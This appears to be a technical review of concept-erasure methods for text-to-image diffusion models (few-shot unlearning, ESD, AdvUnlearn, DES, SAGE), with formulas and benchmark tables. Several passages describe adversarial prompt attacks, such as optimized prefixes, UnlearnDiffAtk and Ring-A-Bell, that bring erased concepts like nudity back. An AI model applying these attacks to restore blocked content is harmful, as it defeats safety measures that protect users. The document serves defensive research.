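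In image generation, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had already tried reversing the loss with a cap. They minimized

max(1 − L, 0) + λ ‖change in weights‖,

so the upward push ended once L reached 1, and the second term penalized large changes. If L is averaged over the numbers in the grid, 1 is about the error of a denoiser that always guesses zero. Closely related concepts still deteriorated, and the team turned to a method with an explicit replacement, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". They had been changing the denoiser, however. Fuchi and Takagi knew of this experiment and expected that a slight change to the encoder would do less harm.

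### Textual inversion run backwards

Fuchi and Takagi started from textual inversion, a method for adding concepts. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* to teach a model a new word from a few pictures, for example of someone's own teapot. They gave the made-up word an input vector and adjusted only that vector until captions containing the word led the model to reconstruct the pictures. They used the loss given above and captions from similar templates.

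| | Textual inversion | Few-shot unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| What changes | the input vector of one new token | about 59 million encoder weights |
| Direction of the loss | down | up |
| Updates | 5,000 | 8 or 10 |
| Prompts that don't name the concept | unchanged | can change |

Fuchi and Takagi asked whether a technique that gives a model specific knowledge could also make it forget. Their method doesn't exactly reverse the technique. An exact reversal would change only the input vectors for the tokens in "Snoopy", so prompts without those tokens would be unaffected.

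Kumari and colleagues tested a similar method, training only the token vectors and using a replacement concept instead of a reversed loss. Small spelling mistakes brought the erased concept back, probably because the tokenizer splits a misspelled name into different tokens, whose vectors had not changed. Training the encoder's shared blocks has a better chance of erasing the concept for misspelled names too, because they also pass through those blocks. But so do all other prompts, so the training can affect them as well.

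### Concepts, speed and scores

Fuchi and Takagi erased objects (the Eiffel Tower, bananas), characters (Snoopy, Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat) and the styles of Monet and Van Gogh. They also tried erasing the ten image classes of Imagenette, which include golf balls and chainsaws. Their preprint contains no tests on real people or nudity.

Like ESD, UCE and SPM were slower than few-shot unlearning, which erased Van Gogh's style in seven or eight seconds. UCE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention with a closed-form formula, took 10 minutes, and SPM, which trains small adapters for the denoiser, took two and a half hours. Few-shot unlearning also erased Snoopy, R2D2 and Mickey Mouse one after another in the same encoder, and none of them reappeared.

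They judged most results by eye, because they thought the available measures unsuitable. In their view, the right standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the concept, and nobody can afford to train one for each test. They did report CLIP scores, with these results after erasing Monet's style:

| Style named in the prompt | Original model | SPM | UCE | Few-shot unlearning |
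|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 0.276 | 0.235 | 0.273 | 0.179 |
| Van Gogh | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.264 | 0.207 |
| Picasso | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Fuchi and Takagi read this as evidence that their method erases styles more effectively, and the drop for Monet is the largest. But the score for Van Gogh, who was not a target for erasure, fell by more than half as much as Monet's. SPM erased less but barely changed the scores for the other two painters. ESD's scores, not shown here, match the original model's to the last digit for all three painters, which suggests that the ESD run had no effect or that the table contains an error.

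Objects fared better. After the team erased the Eiffel Tower, the score for the Arc de Triomphe fell from 0.286 to 0.281, and the score for Tokyo Tower, which has a similar shape, fell from 0.283 to 0.262. The harm seems to grow with similarity to the erased concept. Three painters and two landmarks are too few to establish this, but one would expect it from a method that relies on small movements in a shared space.

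Fuchi and Takagi describe erasure on Imagenette as highly effective, but they also show it failing for churches and parachutes. They suggest that "church" covers such a large region of the encoder's space that a small change doesn't move out of it.

### Drift to a similar concept

After the loss was raised, the model still drew some kind of tower for "Eiffel Tower", though it could have produced noise or an arbitrary scene. Similarly, Snoopy became a dog, Grumpy Cat became an ordinary cat, and the banana became something like a generic fruit.

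Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to CLIP's embedding space, where related meanings lie close together, so a small change in the encoder moves a prompt to a neighbouring concept. The four photographs probably matter too, because they show different views of the same distinctive structure. Losing that structure raises the loss on all of them, while losing the general idea of a tower may take more updates. If so, the prompt moves to "tower" only when training stops early, and further training would move it to a less sensible concept.

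Tests with different images support the idea that the images affect what the prompt comes to mean. When four generated pictures of the Eiffel Tower replaced the real ones, the prompt's meaning shifted to "building". With two real photographs, the tower was only partly erased. Training on two images makes half as many updates as training on four, but Fuchi and Takagi doubt that this was the reason, because with four images the tower was mostly gone after four updates. When random noise replaced the photographs, the tower remained clearly recognizable.

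Because of this drift, the user doesn't have to choose a replacement, known as an anchor concept. UCE does need one, so Fuchi and Takagi had ChatGPT choose the anchors for their comparison. "Paris" was a reasonable anchor for the Eiffel Tower and gave views of the city, but "Internet Meme" was a poor one for Grumpy Cat and gave poor pictures. The poor pictures reflect the choice of anchor more than UCE itself, since "cat" was an obvious alternative.

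Without an anchor, however, nobody controls what the model generates instead. Another tower is a harmless substitute for the Eiffel Tower, but the nearest neighbour of a nude might be a barely dressed figure, and that of a living artist's style might be a close imitation. A developer removing such concepts would probably prefer to choose the replacement.

### Which weights matter

Fuchi and Takagi also looked for the part of the encoder that holds a concept. Basu and colleagues had traced visual attributes to the first self-attention layer, but training only that layer did not erase Snoopy. Training only the feed-forward networks erased him by the fifth pass, and training the last self-attention layer as well erased him sooner. Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the feed-forward networks, as earlier studies had found for language models.

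The result may mostly reflect the training budget. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and the Adam optimizer, ten updates can move any single weight by only about 0.0001. The first self-attention layer has about 2.4 million weights, compared with 57 million in the feed-forward networks, so training it alone allows a much smaller total change. Basu and colleagues computed their edit of that layer directly, so its size was not limited in this way. HiRM, a later method, trains only the encoder's first block.

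### Harder tests and later designs

The prompts in Fuchi and Takagi's comparisons name the erased concept, and the preprint has no adversarial prompts. It therefore gives no evidence on whether the erasure holds when users try to get around it or describe the concept in other words.

In a later paper, *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested eleven other erasure methods with prompts that GPT-4o wrote to suggest a concept without naming it, such as a description of a lone oak under a swirling starry sky for Van Gogh. They scored each method from 0 to 1, giving zero to any picture that still showed the concept. For artists' styles, average scores were between 0.93 and 0.98 when the prompt named the artist, but only between 0.18 and 0.58 when it didn't. They also found that Imagenette's classes were so easy to erase that they didn't separate good methods from bad ones, and that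 cats, dogs and frogs were harder to erase. This weakens their earlier Imagenette results, although they did not include the few-shot method in the new test.

Few-shot unlearning is best seen as an early demonstration that a very small change to the encoder can remove a named concept. Later methods replaced most of its parts. TEA aligns concept prompts with safe ones, which gives training a target, as in Safe-CLIP. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and adds a retain set of ordinary COCO captions, so preserving other concepts no longer depends on stopping training in time. The extra protection makes training slow, and Fuchi and Takagi left AdvUnlearn out of their 2025 comparison because their reimplementation took more than five hours per concept.

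A retain set of everyday captions doesn't protect a concept's close neighbours either. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased one artist at a time and used CLIP to check whether the model could still imitate similar artists. Accuracy was 69.0% for the original model, 40.3% after ESD and 27.4% after AdvUnlearn.

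## AdvUnlearn: training the encoder against adversarial prompts

A model can stop drawing nudity for ordinary prompts and still draw it for slightly altered ones. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose denoiser had been fine-tuned with ESD. It drew nudity for 20.42% of the original test prompts and for 76.05% of the same prompts after an attack optimized them.

Before each update to the encoder, AdvUnlearn (Zhang et al., 2024) searches for a change to the prompt that brings the concept back. The update then trains the encoder to withstand that change. The idea comes from image classification, where developers train classifiers on images that an optimizer has slightly altered to fool them. AdvUnlearn takes its erasing loss from ESD.

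### The ESD objective

ESD stands for Erased Stable Diffusion and comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They wanted a model that makes an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η.

P(x) is the original model's probability of producing image x, P(c | x) is the probability that x deserves the label c, and η sets the strength of erasure. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c | x) is the gradient of log P(x | c) minus that of log P(x), and a diffusion model's noise estimates supply both. Write ε₀(x_t | c) for the original model's noise estimate on a noisy image x_t with prompt c, and ∅ for the empty prompt. The new model's estimate for c should then be

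target(c) = ε₀(x_t | ∅) − η · ( ε₀(x_t | c) − ε₀(x_t | ∅) ).

ESD reverses the sign of classifier-free guidance, subtracting the difference that the prompt makes instead of adding it. With η = 1, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the target is as far from the empty prompt's estimate as the concept's estimate is, but in the opposite direction.

Training minimizes the squared distance to the target, where ε is the estimate of the model in training:

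L_ESD(c) = E ‖ ε(x_t | c) − target(c) ‖².

A frozen copy of the original model computes the target. The model being trained generates the noisy images by partly denoising random noise under the prompt c, so ESD needs only the concept's name, not photographs. The loss has a definite minimum, where the estimate equals the target, so Gandikota and colleagues could train for a thousand updates. Few-shot unlearning instead increases an error and has to stop after about ten.

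They trained only the denoiser, choosing which weights to train based on the concept. For artists' styles, they trained the cross-attention layers, which take the prompt as input. For nudity, they trained all the other layers, because those contribute to a visual concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, and nudity should disappear in both cases. By that reasoning, nudity is an awkward target for an encoder method, since changes to the encoder can affect the picture only through cross-attention.

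The loss carries over to the encoder unchanged. The estimate ε(x_t | c) now comes from the frozen denoiser conditioned on the retrained encoder's embedding τ′(c), and the gradient passes back through the denoiser, as in few-shot unlearning. The encoder must therefore produce an embedding that makes the frozen denoiser output the reversed estimate. Such an embedding may not exist, because the denoiser was trained on descriptions of pictures, and "the opposite of a nude" doesn't describe a picture.

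### The attack inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn solves two nested problems. The inner one looks for an altered prompt c′, close to the concept prompt c, that undoes the erasure:

c* = the c′ near c that minimizes E ‖ ε(x_t | c′) − ε₀(x_t | c) ‖².

The formula compares the erased model's estimate for the altered prompt with the original model's estimate for the plain one. If the two match, the altered prompt makes the erased model draw what the original would have drawn from the plain prompt. The outer problem is then to retrain the model to minimize L_ESD(c*), the erasing loss at the altered prompt.

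In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. In AdvUnlearn, the attacker instead tries to imitate the original model, so Zhang and colleagues treat the method as a two-level optimization with a different loss at each level.

Each iteration begins with a random vector placed in front of the prompt's token vectors. This prefix doesn't have to correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so the program can adjust it directly by gradient descent. The program takes 30 steps with the encoder fixed, then updates the encoder once on the prompt with the prefix attached, and discards the prefix. Training runs for 1,000 iterations.

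Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the prompt with the optimized vector and adding the vector to the prompt's own token vectors. For nudity, the ASR was 36.63% with replacement and 45.07% with addition, compared with 21.13% with the prefix. The prefix may work better because CLIP's causal attention lets a vector at the front influence every later position.

The test may also favour AdvUnlearn. Unless stated otherwise, its ASR figures come from UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that adds five optimized tokens to the start of nudity prompts and three to the start of style and object prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose this attack because its loss differs from the one in the training loop, so the encoder has not trained against it. But training also altered the start of the prompt, so an attack that rewrote the middle or end would be a more independent test.

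P4D, which attacks the model at test time by optimizing the loss used in training, succeeded on 19.72% of nudity prompts, slightly less often than UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Why training needs a retain set

Zhang and colleagues first added the attack to ESD in the denoiser and changed nothing else. The ASR for nudity fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, and pictures from harmless prompts became visibly less realistic. ESD's loss does not constrain what the model generates for unrelated prompts. This does fairly little harm when plain ESD trains the denoiser, but the attack keeps producing new prompts to suppress, and suppressing them changes the model more.

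They therefore added a second term to the outer loss, which now reads

L_ESD(c*) + γ · E ‖ ε(x_t | r) − ε₀(x_t | r) ‖²,

where r is a harmless prompt from a retain set and γ is a weight. The new term penalizes any difference between the trained and original models' noise estimates for r. Safe-CLIP's preservation losses hold the embeddings themselves in place. AdvUnlearn lets an embedding move as long as the denoiser responds to it as before.

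The retain set holds 243 prompts, and each update uses five chosen at random. Each prompt puts the name of a COCO object class into the template "a photo of ...". A language model removed any prompt likely to produce the erased concept, including prompts that emphasize attractive clothing or focus on parts of the body.

This filter turned out to matter a great deal. Here are the results for a nudity-erased encoder with four retain sets of equal size:

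| Source of the object classes | Filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |

Filtering probably helps because a retained prompt that leans towards nudity trains the encoder to preserve part of what the other term is removing. The gap between COCO and ImageNet is harder to explain. Altogether, the choice of harmless prompts changes the ASR by 30 percentage points, about as much as the attack did in the denoiser, so results are likely to differ with another retain set.

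Raising the weight γ more predictably improves the CLIP score but makes attacks more successful. For nudity, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and the attack success rate (ASR) from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

### Denoiser or encoder

With the retain set in place, the denoiser produced ordinary pictures again but lost most of its new robustness, with an ASR of 64.79%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the text encoder instead. The comparison for nudity looks like this:

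| Method | Trained part | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Applying plain ESD to the encoder instead of the denoiser blocks far more adversarial prompts, cutting the ASR by 70 percentage points without any adversarial training. But it also more than triples FID on captions unrelated to nudity.

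Both effects probably have the same cause. Similar meanings lie close together in the encoder's output, so a change that moves "nudity" also moves its synonyms and the odd token strings used in attacks. Unless training constrains the encoder's other outputs, the change also moves unrelated captions, such as those about buses and kitchens. The denoiser's weights also process every prompt, so shared weights alone can't explain why the two components respond differently. But the denoiser's knowledge is scattered, as Basu and colleagues found, so training it may block one route from text to nudity and leave others open, which would limit both the erasure and the damage.

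The ASR of 3.52% may also be low partly because the model is damaged. If a model's images no longer follow its prompts, an attacker can't steer it with prompts either. ScissorHands and EraseDiff, which train the denoiser, are extreme examples. In the same tests, their ASRs were 7.04% and 2.11% and their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and their models produced much the same image whatever the prompt. ESD on the encoder does less damage, but its low ASR is still not comparable with that of a model that works.

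The most important result is therefore in the last row of the table, where AdvUnlearn on the encoder has about the same FID as AdvUnlearn on the denoiser but a third of its ASR. Training the encoder gives much stronger erasure for about the same damage to the model, as measured by FID.

It's less clear how much the adversarial training contributes. When both methods are applied to the text encoder, AdvUnlearn has a higher ASR than ESD (21.13% versus 3.52%), because the retain set that keeps the pictures usable also undoes part of the erasure. The comparison doesn't include a run with ESD and the retain set but no attack, which would separate the effect of the adversarial training from that of the retain set. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the attack from 30 steps to one, the ASR rose to 28.87%, which is some indirect evidence that the attack helps.

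Li and colleagues extended the comparison by running AdvUnlearn on the denoiser for a style and an object. The next table puts their results beside those of Zhang and colleagues, with the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk in each case:

| Erased concept | ESD, denoiser | AdvUnlearn, denoiser | AdvUnlearn, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 64.79% | 21.13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 38% | 2% |
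| Church | 60% | 58% | 6% |

AdvUnlearn is hardly better than plain ESD for these two concepts when it trains the denoiser. The encoder version also has the lower FID for both, at 16.96 against 19.42 for Van Gogh and 18.06 against 20.32 for churches.

Li and colleagues instead blame the denoiser's poor results on the choice of erasure target. AdvUnlearn steers away from one word, "nudity", but Li and colleagues found that ESD had barely changed the model's response to some related words, such as "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Their method, AEGIS, optimizes an embedding that should lie near the centre of this group of words, and steers the denoiser away from it. In place of a retain set, AEGIS pulls the weights back towards their original values whenever that pull conflicts with the erasure.

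AEGIS trains only the denoiser, but for nudity it reaches an ASR of 8.45% and an FID of 17.43, both better than AdvUnlearn's results from training the encoder. The two methods tie at an ASR of 6% for churches, and AdvUnlearn has the lower ASR for Van Gogh, 2% against 12%. So training the encoder worked better with ESD's target and AdvUnlearn's retain set, but a well-chosen target can make the denoiser robust too.

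### Nudity, styles and objects

Zhang and colleagues erased one style and four objects besides nudity, each in a separate encoder:

| Erased concept | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Nudity | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| Church | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 17.92 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 14% | 17.78 | 0.306 |
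| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 17.26 | 0.307 |

The team used NudeNet to check the nudity pictures, and image classifiers trained on paintings and on ImageNet to check the others. They tested each object with only 50 prompts, written by GPT-4, so the 6% for churches is three pictures.

AdvUnlearn erases styles and objects well. ScissorHands also reached 6% for churches, but with an FID of 68.02. The sample pictures suggest that the encoder drops the erased word and keeps the rest of the prompt. "Garbage truck in a parking lot" produces a parking lot, and "Baby tench in a pond" produces a human baby in a pond. The classifier would count the second image as a successful erasure, although it doesn't show what the user meant.

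Nudity is harder to remove, and removing it does more harm to the model's other outputs. The CLIP score on harmless captions falls from 0.311 to 0.290. SalUn, which trains selected weights of the denoiser, was the only method in the main comparison with a lower ASR for nudity (11.27%) than AdvUnlearn. SalUn's FID is much worse, at 33.62, but its CLIP score of 0.287 is almost the same as AdvUnlearn's, although Zhang and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn is much better on both measures. ESD on the denoiser keeps a CLIP score of 0.302.

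Farashah and colleagues found a similar drop with a different set of captions in 2026, from 31.45 to 29.17 with scores multiplied by 100. AdvUnlearn also loses accuracy on TIFA.

The nudity encoder's CLIP score is lower partly because the retain set has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. But even a weight of 0.7 raised the score only to 0.300, still below the score for every style and object in the table. The concept itself probably matters more, because many everyday captions mention people, bodies or clothes, while few mention churches. The filter also removes the prompts closest to nudity from the retain set, so harmless captions about people may get the least protection.

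The nudity encoder's robustness varies with the attack. Two other methods of finding adversarial text, PEZ and PH2P, succeeded only 3.52% and 5.63% of the time, while learned embeddings, which need not correspond to real words, brought nudity back in 39.44% of cases. Farashah and colleagues measured an average ASR of 1.38% against three collections of ready-made adversarial prompts. Most of the remaining weakness thus appears when an attacker can optimize against the erased model.

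A separate retest broadly confirms the white-box result. *EraseFlow* (2025) reports an ASR of 16.94% for AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, compared with 78.81% for ESD. EraseFlow is also an erasure method, which trains over all the denoising steps. Its ASR was 33.89% alone and 1.42% when combined with AdvUnlearn, so each method seems to block many of the prompts that get past the other.

### How many layers to train

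Basu and colleagues' work on the first self-attention layer had suggested that a small edit near the input is enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, by training only the first N of the encoder's twelve blocks for different values of N.

Training only the first block gave satisfactory robustness and image quality for styles and objects. Nudity required training more blocks, which continued to lower the ASR but also slightly lowered the CLIP score.

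This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Basu and colleagues used ordinary prompts. Editing the first layer can change what a particular word contributes, which may be enough to erase a concept when the prompt names it with that word, but an attacker can avoid the word. "Van Gogh" and "church" have few substitutes, whereas many combinations of words can suggest a naked body. If only the first block has changed, the eleven frozen blocks above it can still assemble that meaning from other words. That would explain the pattern, though Zhang and colleagues conclude only that nudity is the more challenging case.

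Every run in the experiment started at the first block, so the number of trained weights grew with depth. Erasing nudity might therefore require the later blocks in particular, or it might just require more weights than one block provides. Training only the last few blocks would help distinguish these explanations. Where the loss is applied could also matter. HiRM, a later method by Lee and colleagues, trains only the first block but sets its target at the output of the last one.

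### The cost of the attack

Every attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the frozen denoiser, so the encoder's small size does little to reduce AdvUnlearn's training time. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, an iteration with 30 attack steps takes 78.57 seconds, so 1,000 iterations would take almost 22 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a faster variant with a single attack step. It starts from a random prefix δ₀ and moves every coordinate by the same amount α, in whichever direction lowers the attack's loss:

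δ = δ₀ − α · sign(∇L_attack).

Image classification uses the same shortcut, called the fast gradient sign method. With the shortcut, an iteration takes 12.13 seconds and the whole run takes about three and a half hours. FID rises slightly, from 19.34 to 19.92, and ASR rises from 21.13% to 28.87%, which is still less than half the ASR of AdvUnlearn on the denoiser with the full attack.

These timings imply that each attack step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of an iteration takes almost 10. Training would take nearly three hours even without the attack, because the program would still have to produce noisy images and compute the erasing and retain terms.

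Other teams report different training times. Farashah and colleagues give about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD. *UnHype* (2026), which presents another erasure method, gives 146.62 minutes for AdvUnlearn on an RTX 4090. Faster hardware can explain only part of the ninefold gap between the A6000 and RTX 4090 times, and the *UnHype* figure is closer to what one would expect from the one-step variant or a shorter run. Each figure is for training one encoder to erase one concept, but a developer needs to do this only once and can reuse the encoder in some other models.

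## DES and SAGE: what erasure does to unrelated prompts

AdvUnlearn takes hours to train and makes the pictures for harmless prompts less accurate. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung (2025) trained DES (Distorting Embedding Space) in 90 seconds, and the usual quality measures hardly changed. A second team then tested DES and its rivals with detailed questions about each picture. They found larger losses than the usual measures had shown, and designed SAGE to repair them.

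### Targets far from the concept

Like Safe-CLIP, DES moves the embedding of each unsafe prompt to a target, but it chooses very different targets. Safe-CLIP uses the matching safe caption, and SafeR-CLIP uses the most similar one. Ahn and Jung look for the least similar one. Let τ be the original encoder, uᵢ an unsafe prompt and sⱼ any safe prompt in the dataset. The starting point for the target is

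sᵢ* = the sⱼ that minimizes cos(τ(uᵢ), τ(sⱼ)).

The data are 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of CoPro, a public dataset. For a sentence about a runway model in a revealing outfit, the search picks one about a van parked at an eco-village. Ahn and Jung assumed that moving unsafe prompts further would make the erasure more robust.

Even these distant safe prompts had a positive cosine similarity with the word "nudity". Ahn and Jung therefore subtracted the nudity direction from each one:

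tᵢ = τ(sᵢ*) − α n̂.

Here n̂ is the original embedding of "nudity" scaled to length 1, and α is 200. The target's similarity with "nudity" is negative when α exceeds the safe embedding's component along n̂.

Ahn and Jung compared several targets in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ASR is an average over four sets of adversarial prompts, and the CLIP score, multiplied by 100, is for harmless COCO captions.

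| Target for an unsafe prompt | ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe prompt | 54.13% | 26.32 |
| Random safe prompt | 44.39% | 25.82 |
| Least similar safe prompt | 38.50% | 25.75 |
| Least similar, α = 100 | 9.10% | 26.00 |
| Least similar, α = 200 | 0.52% | 25.52 |
| Least similar, α = 300 | 0.30% | 24.87 |

Most of the drop in ASR comes from the subtraction. Choosing distant prompts lowers the ASR by about 16 points, and subtracting nudity from them removes nearly all of the rest. Ahn and Jung didn't try the subtraction with the most similar safe prompts, so we don't know whether distance still helps after the subtraction. A nearby target would probably keep more of the user's request, giving a clothed model instead of a van.

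Some prompts that CoPro labels unsafe are harmless. One describes a carnival attraction with distorted figures, and another describes women marching for their rights after being insulted. DES moves these to distant targets too.

### The three losses

DES trains the whole text encoder with three losses. The first moves unsafe prompts to their targets. With τ′ for the retrained encoder and B for the number of prompts in a batch,

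L_unsafe = (1/B) Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(τ′(uᵢ), tᵢ) ].

The second keeps safe prompts in place:

L_safe = (1/B) Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(τ′(sᵢ), τ(sᵢ)) ] + (1/B) Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(τ′(sᵢ) + α n̂, τ(sᵢ)) ].

The third gives the word "nudity" the meaning of an empty prompt, ∅:

L_nudity = 1 − cos(τ′("nudity"), τ(∅)).

This last loss defends against attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extracts a nudity vector from the encoder and searches for prompts whose embeddings contain it. If "nudity" has the same embedding as an empty prompt, the attack has little to extract.

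The total is 0.3 · L_safe + 0.7 · (L_unsafe + L_nudity).

Ahn and Jung added the second half of L_safe to protect some safe prompts more than others. Adding the nudity direction turns a prompt's vector further if the prompt has little to do with nudity, so the loss is larger for these prompts. The loss is smaller for safe prompts that are more closely related to nudity, which lets their vectors move more freely.

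But the second half of the formula also pulls harmless prompts away from nudity, while the first half pulls them back to where they were. The second half reaches zero when τ′(sᵢ) + α n̂ points in the same direction as τ(sᵢ), which means that τ′(sᵢ) equals some positive multiple of τ(sᵢ) minus α n̂. The addition helped on every measure Ahn and Jung reported. Without it, the ASR was 1.76% instead of 0.52%, and the CLIP score was slightly lower, at 25.43.

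L_safe is essential. With L_unsafe alone, the CLIP score fell to 9.63 and FID rose to 106.34, so the pictures largely stopped following their prompts. Adding L_safe brought the CLIP score to 25.07 and FID to 15.77.

### A cheap method with good scores

DES needs two passes over the data, or roughly 108 updates with batches of 128 prompts. It is faster than AdvUnlearn mostly because every loss compares embeddings, so training never runs the denoiser.

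The 90-second figure is for CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which took 21 GB of graphics memory to train. Larger encoders take longer. The biggest CLIP encoder Ahn and Jung trained took 320 seconds per pass, and T5-XXL, which Flux uses, took 160 minutes, partly because it didn't fit into memory.

After DES erased nudity, the model had an FID of 15.44 on 10,000 COCO captions, better than the original model's 16.57. Its CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52, compared with 23.82 for AdvUnlearn. Judged by these two scores alone, the erasure did almost no harm to images for unrelated prompts.

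Other results in the same paper are less reassuring. ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences, fell from 0.155 to −0.032, though this was still much better than AdvUnlearn's −0.622. Ahn and Jung also compared the quarter of COCO captions most similar to "nudity" with the quarter least similar. The CLIP score fell at least as much for the least similar captions (by 0.99) as for the most similar (by 0.84).

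These averages don't show how much the scores for some individual prompts changed. The score for a prompt about a shirtless man in a hat making lunch dropped from 30.34 to 22.06. The score for a prompt unrelated to nudity, about a school bus and a silver car waiting at a railway crossing, dropped from 28.91 to 24.34.

### What TIFA and GenEval found

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and CLIP score are too coarse to show such damage. FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so a realistic image of two dogs doesn't hurt a model's score even if the user asked for three. Four of the researchers had also worked on SafeR-CLIP, which did badly in the new tests.

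They retested the main methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, a benchmark with 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions (about six per prompt) about whether the pictures match the prompts. The score is the percentage of correct answers. They used Qwen-3-32B to answer the questions instead of the older model in the original TIFA.

They also ran GenEval, which has 553 prompts and checks simpler things, such as whether a picture contains the right number of objects. The GenEval scores in the table below are averages over four tasks: one object, two objects, counting and colour. They left out two harder tasks because the original model almost always fails them. The table includes three methods that edit the denoiser (RECE, STEREO and MACE) and SLD, which changes no weights.

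| Method | TIFA | GenEval | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 |
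| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |

DES loses 4.7 points on TIFA even though its FID improves. The other encoder methods lose between 13 and 16 points. MACE edits the denoiser and loses almost 14, so the problem isn't specific to encoder methods.

The case against the CLIP score is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The CLIP score puts the methods in the same order as TIFA, except for a tie between SLD and DES. But it makes the loss look smaller than it is, because in practice its scale doesn't start at zero. The version of DES trained with L_unsafe alone still scored 9.63. If we take about 10 as the practical minimum, a fall from 26.5 to 25.5 is about 6% of the range, which is close to DES's 6.2% relative loss on TIFA.

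TIFA is more useful for showing which abilities suffer:

| Type of question | Original | DES | AdvUnlearn | Safe-CLIP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 58.1 | 83.5 |
| Material | 83.7 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 83.7 |
| Colour | 79.9 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| Activity | 68.2 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| Counting | 63.6 | 59.3 | 44.5 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| Spatial relations | 52.9 | 51.7 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 53.8 |

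DES loses 13 points on food, far more than on any other type of question, and only about one point on spatial relations. It isn't clear why the loss is largest on food. Safe-CLIP also loses the most on food, 26 points, while AdvUnlearn loses the most on shapes and counting.

Yousaf and colleagues add that the CLIP score of DES's pictures is about the same for every type of question, including food, and conclude that the score doesn't reflect the damage. But they compare a drop in TIFA from the original model with a CLIP score for DES alone. To show that the CLIP score failed to reflect the drop on food, they would also need the original model's CLIP score for each type.

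AdvUnlearn's GenEval results probably reflect its retain set, in which each prompt names a single object. Its accuracy on single objects is 96.3%, close to the original model's 98.1%, but accuracy falls from 34.9% to 20.5% on two objects and from 36.9% to 27.2% on counting. The encoder seems to have lost some of its ability to combine things while still handling single objects well, because training protected that ability.

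The team also gave each model 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, and had GPT-4o grade the pictures. The original model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored about a fifth lower than the original model, a larger drop than its 6% on TIFA.

### Measuring how the embeddings have moved

To explain these losses, Yousaf and colleagues looked at the embeddings of harmless prompts and measured two things. The first is how widely the embeddings are spread out. They scale each embedding zᵢ to length 1, compute the mean z̄, and average the squared distances from it:

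S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖².

The spread ratio is the erased encoder's spread divided by the original encoder's. A ratio below 1 means the prompts have moved closer together.

Three unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 0, 90 and 180 degrees, have a mean of (0, 1/3). For unit vectors, the spread is 1 minus the squared length of the mean, so here it is 1 − 1/9 = 0.889. If the vectors move closer together, to 30, 90 and 150 degrees, the mean becomes (0, 2/3) and the spread falls to 1 − 4/9 = 0.556. The spread ratio is 0.556 / 0.889 = 0.625.

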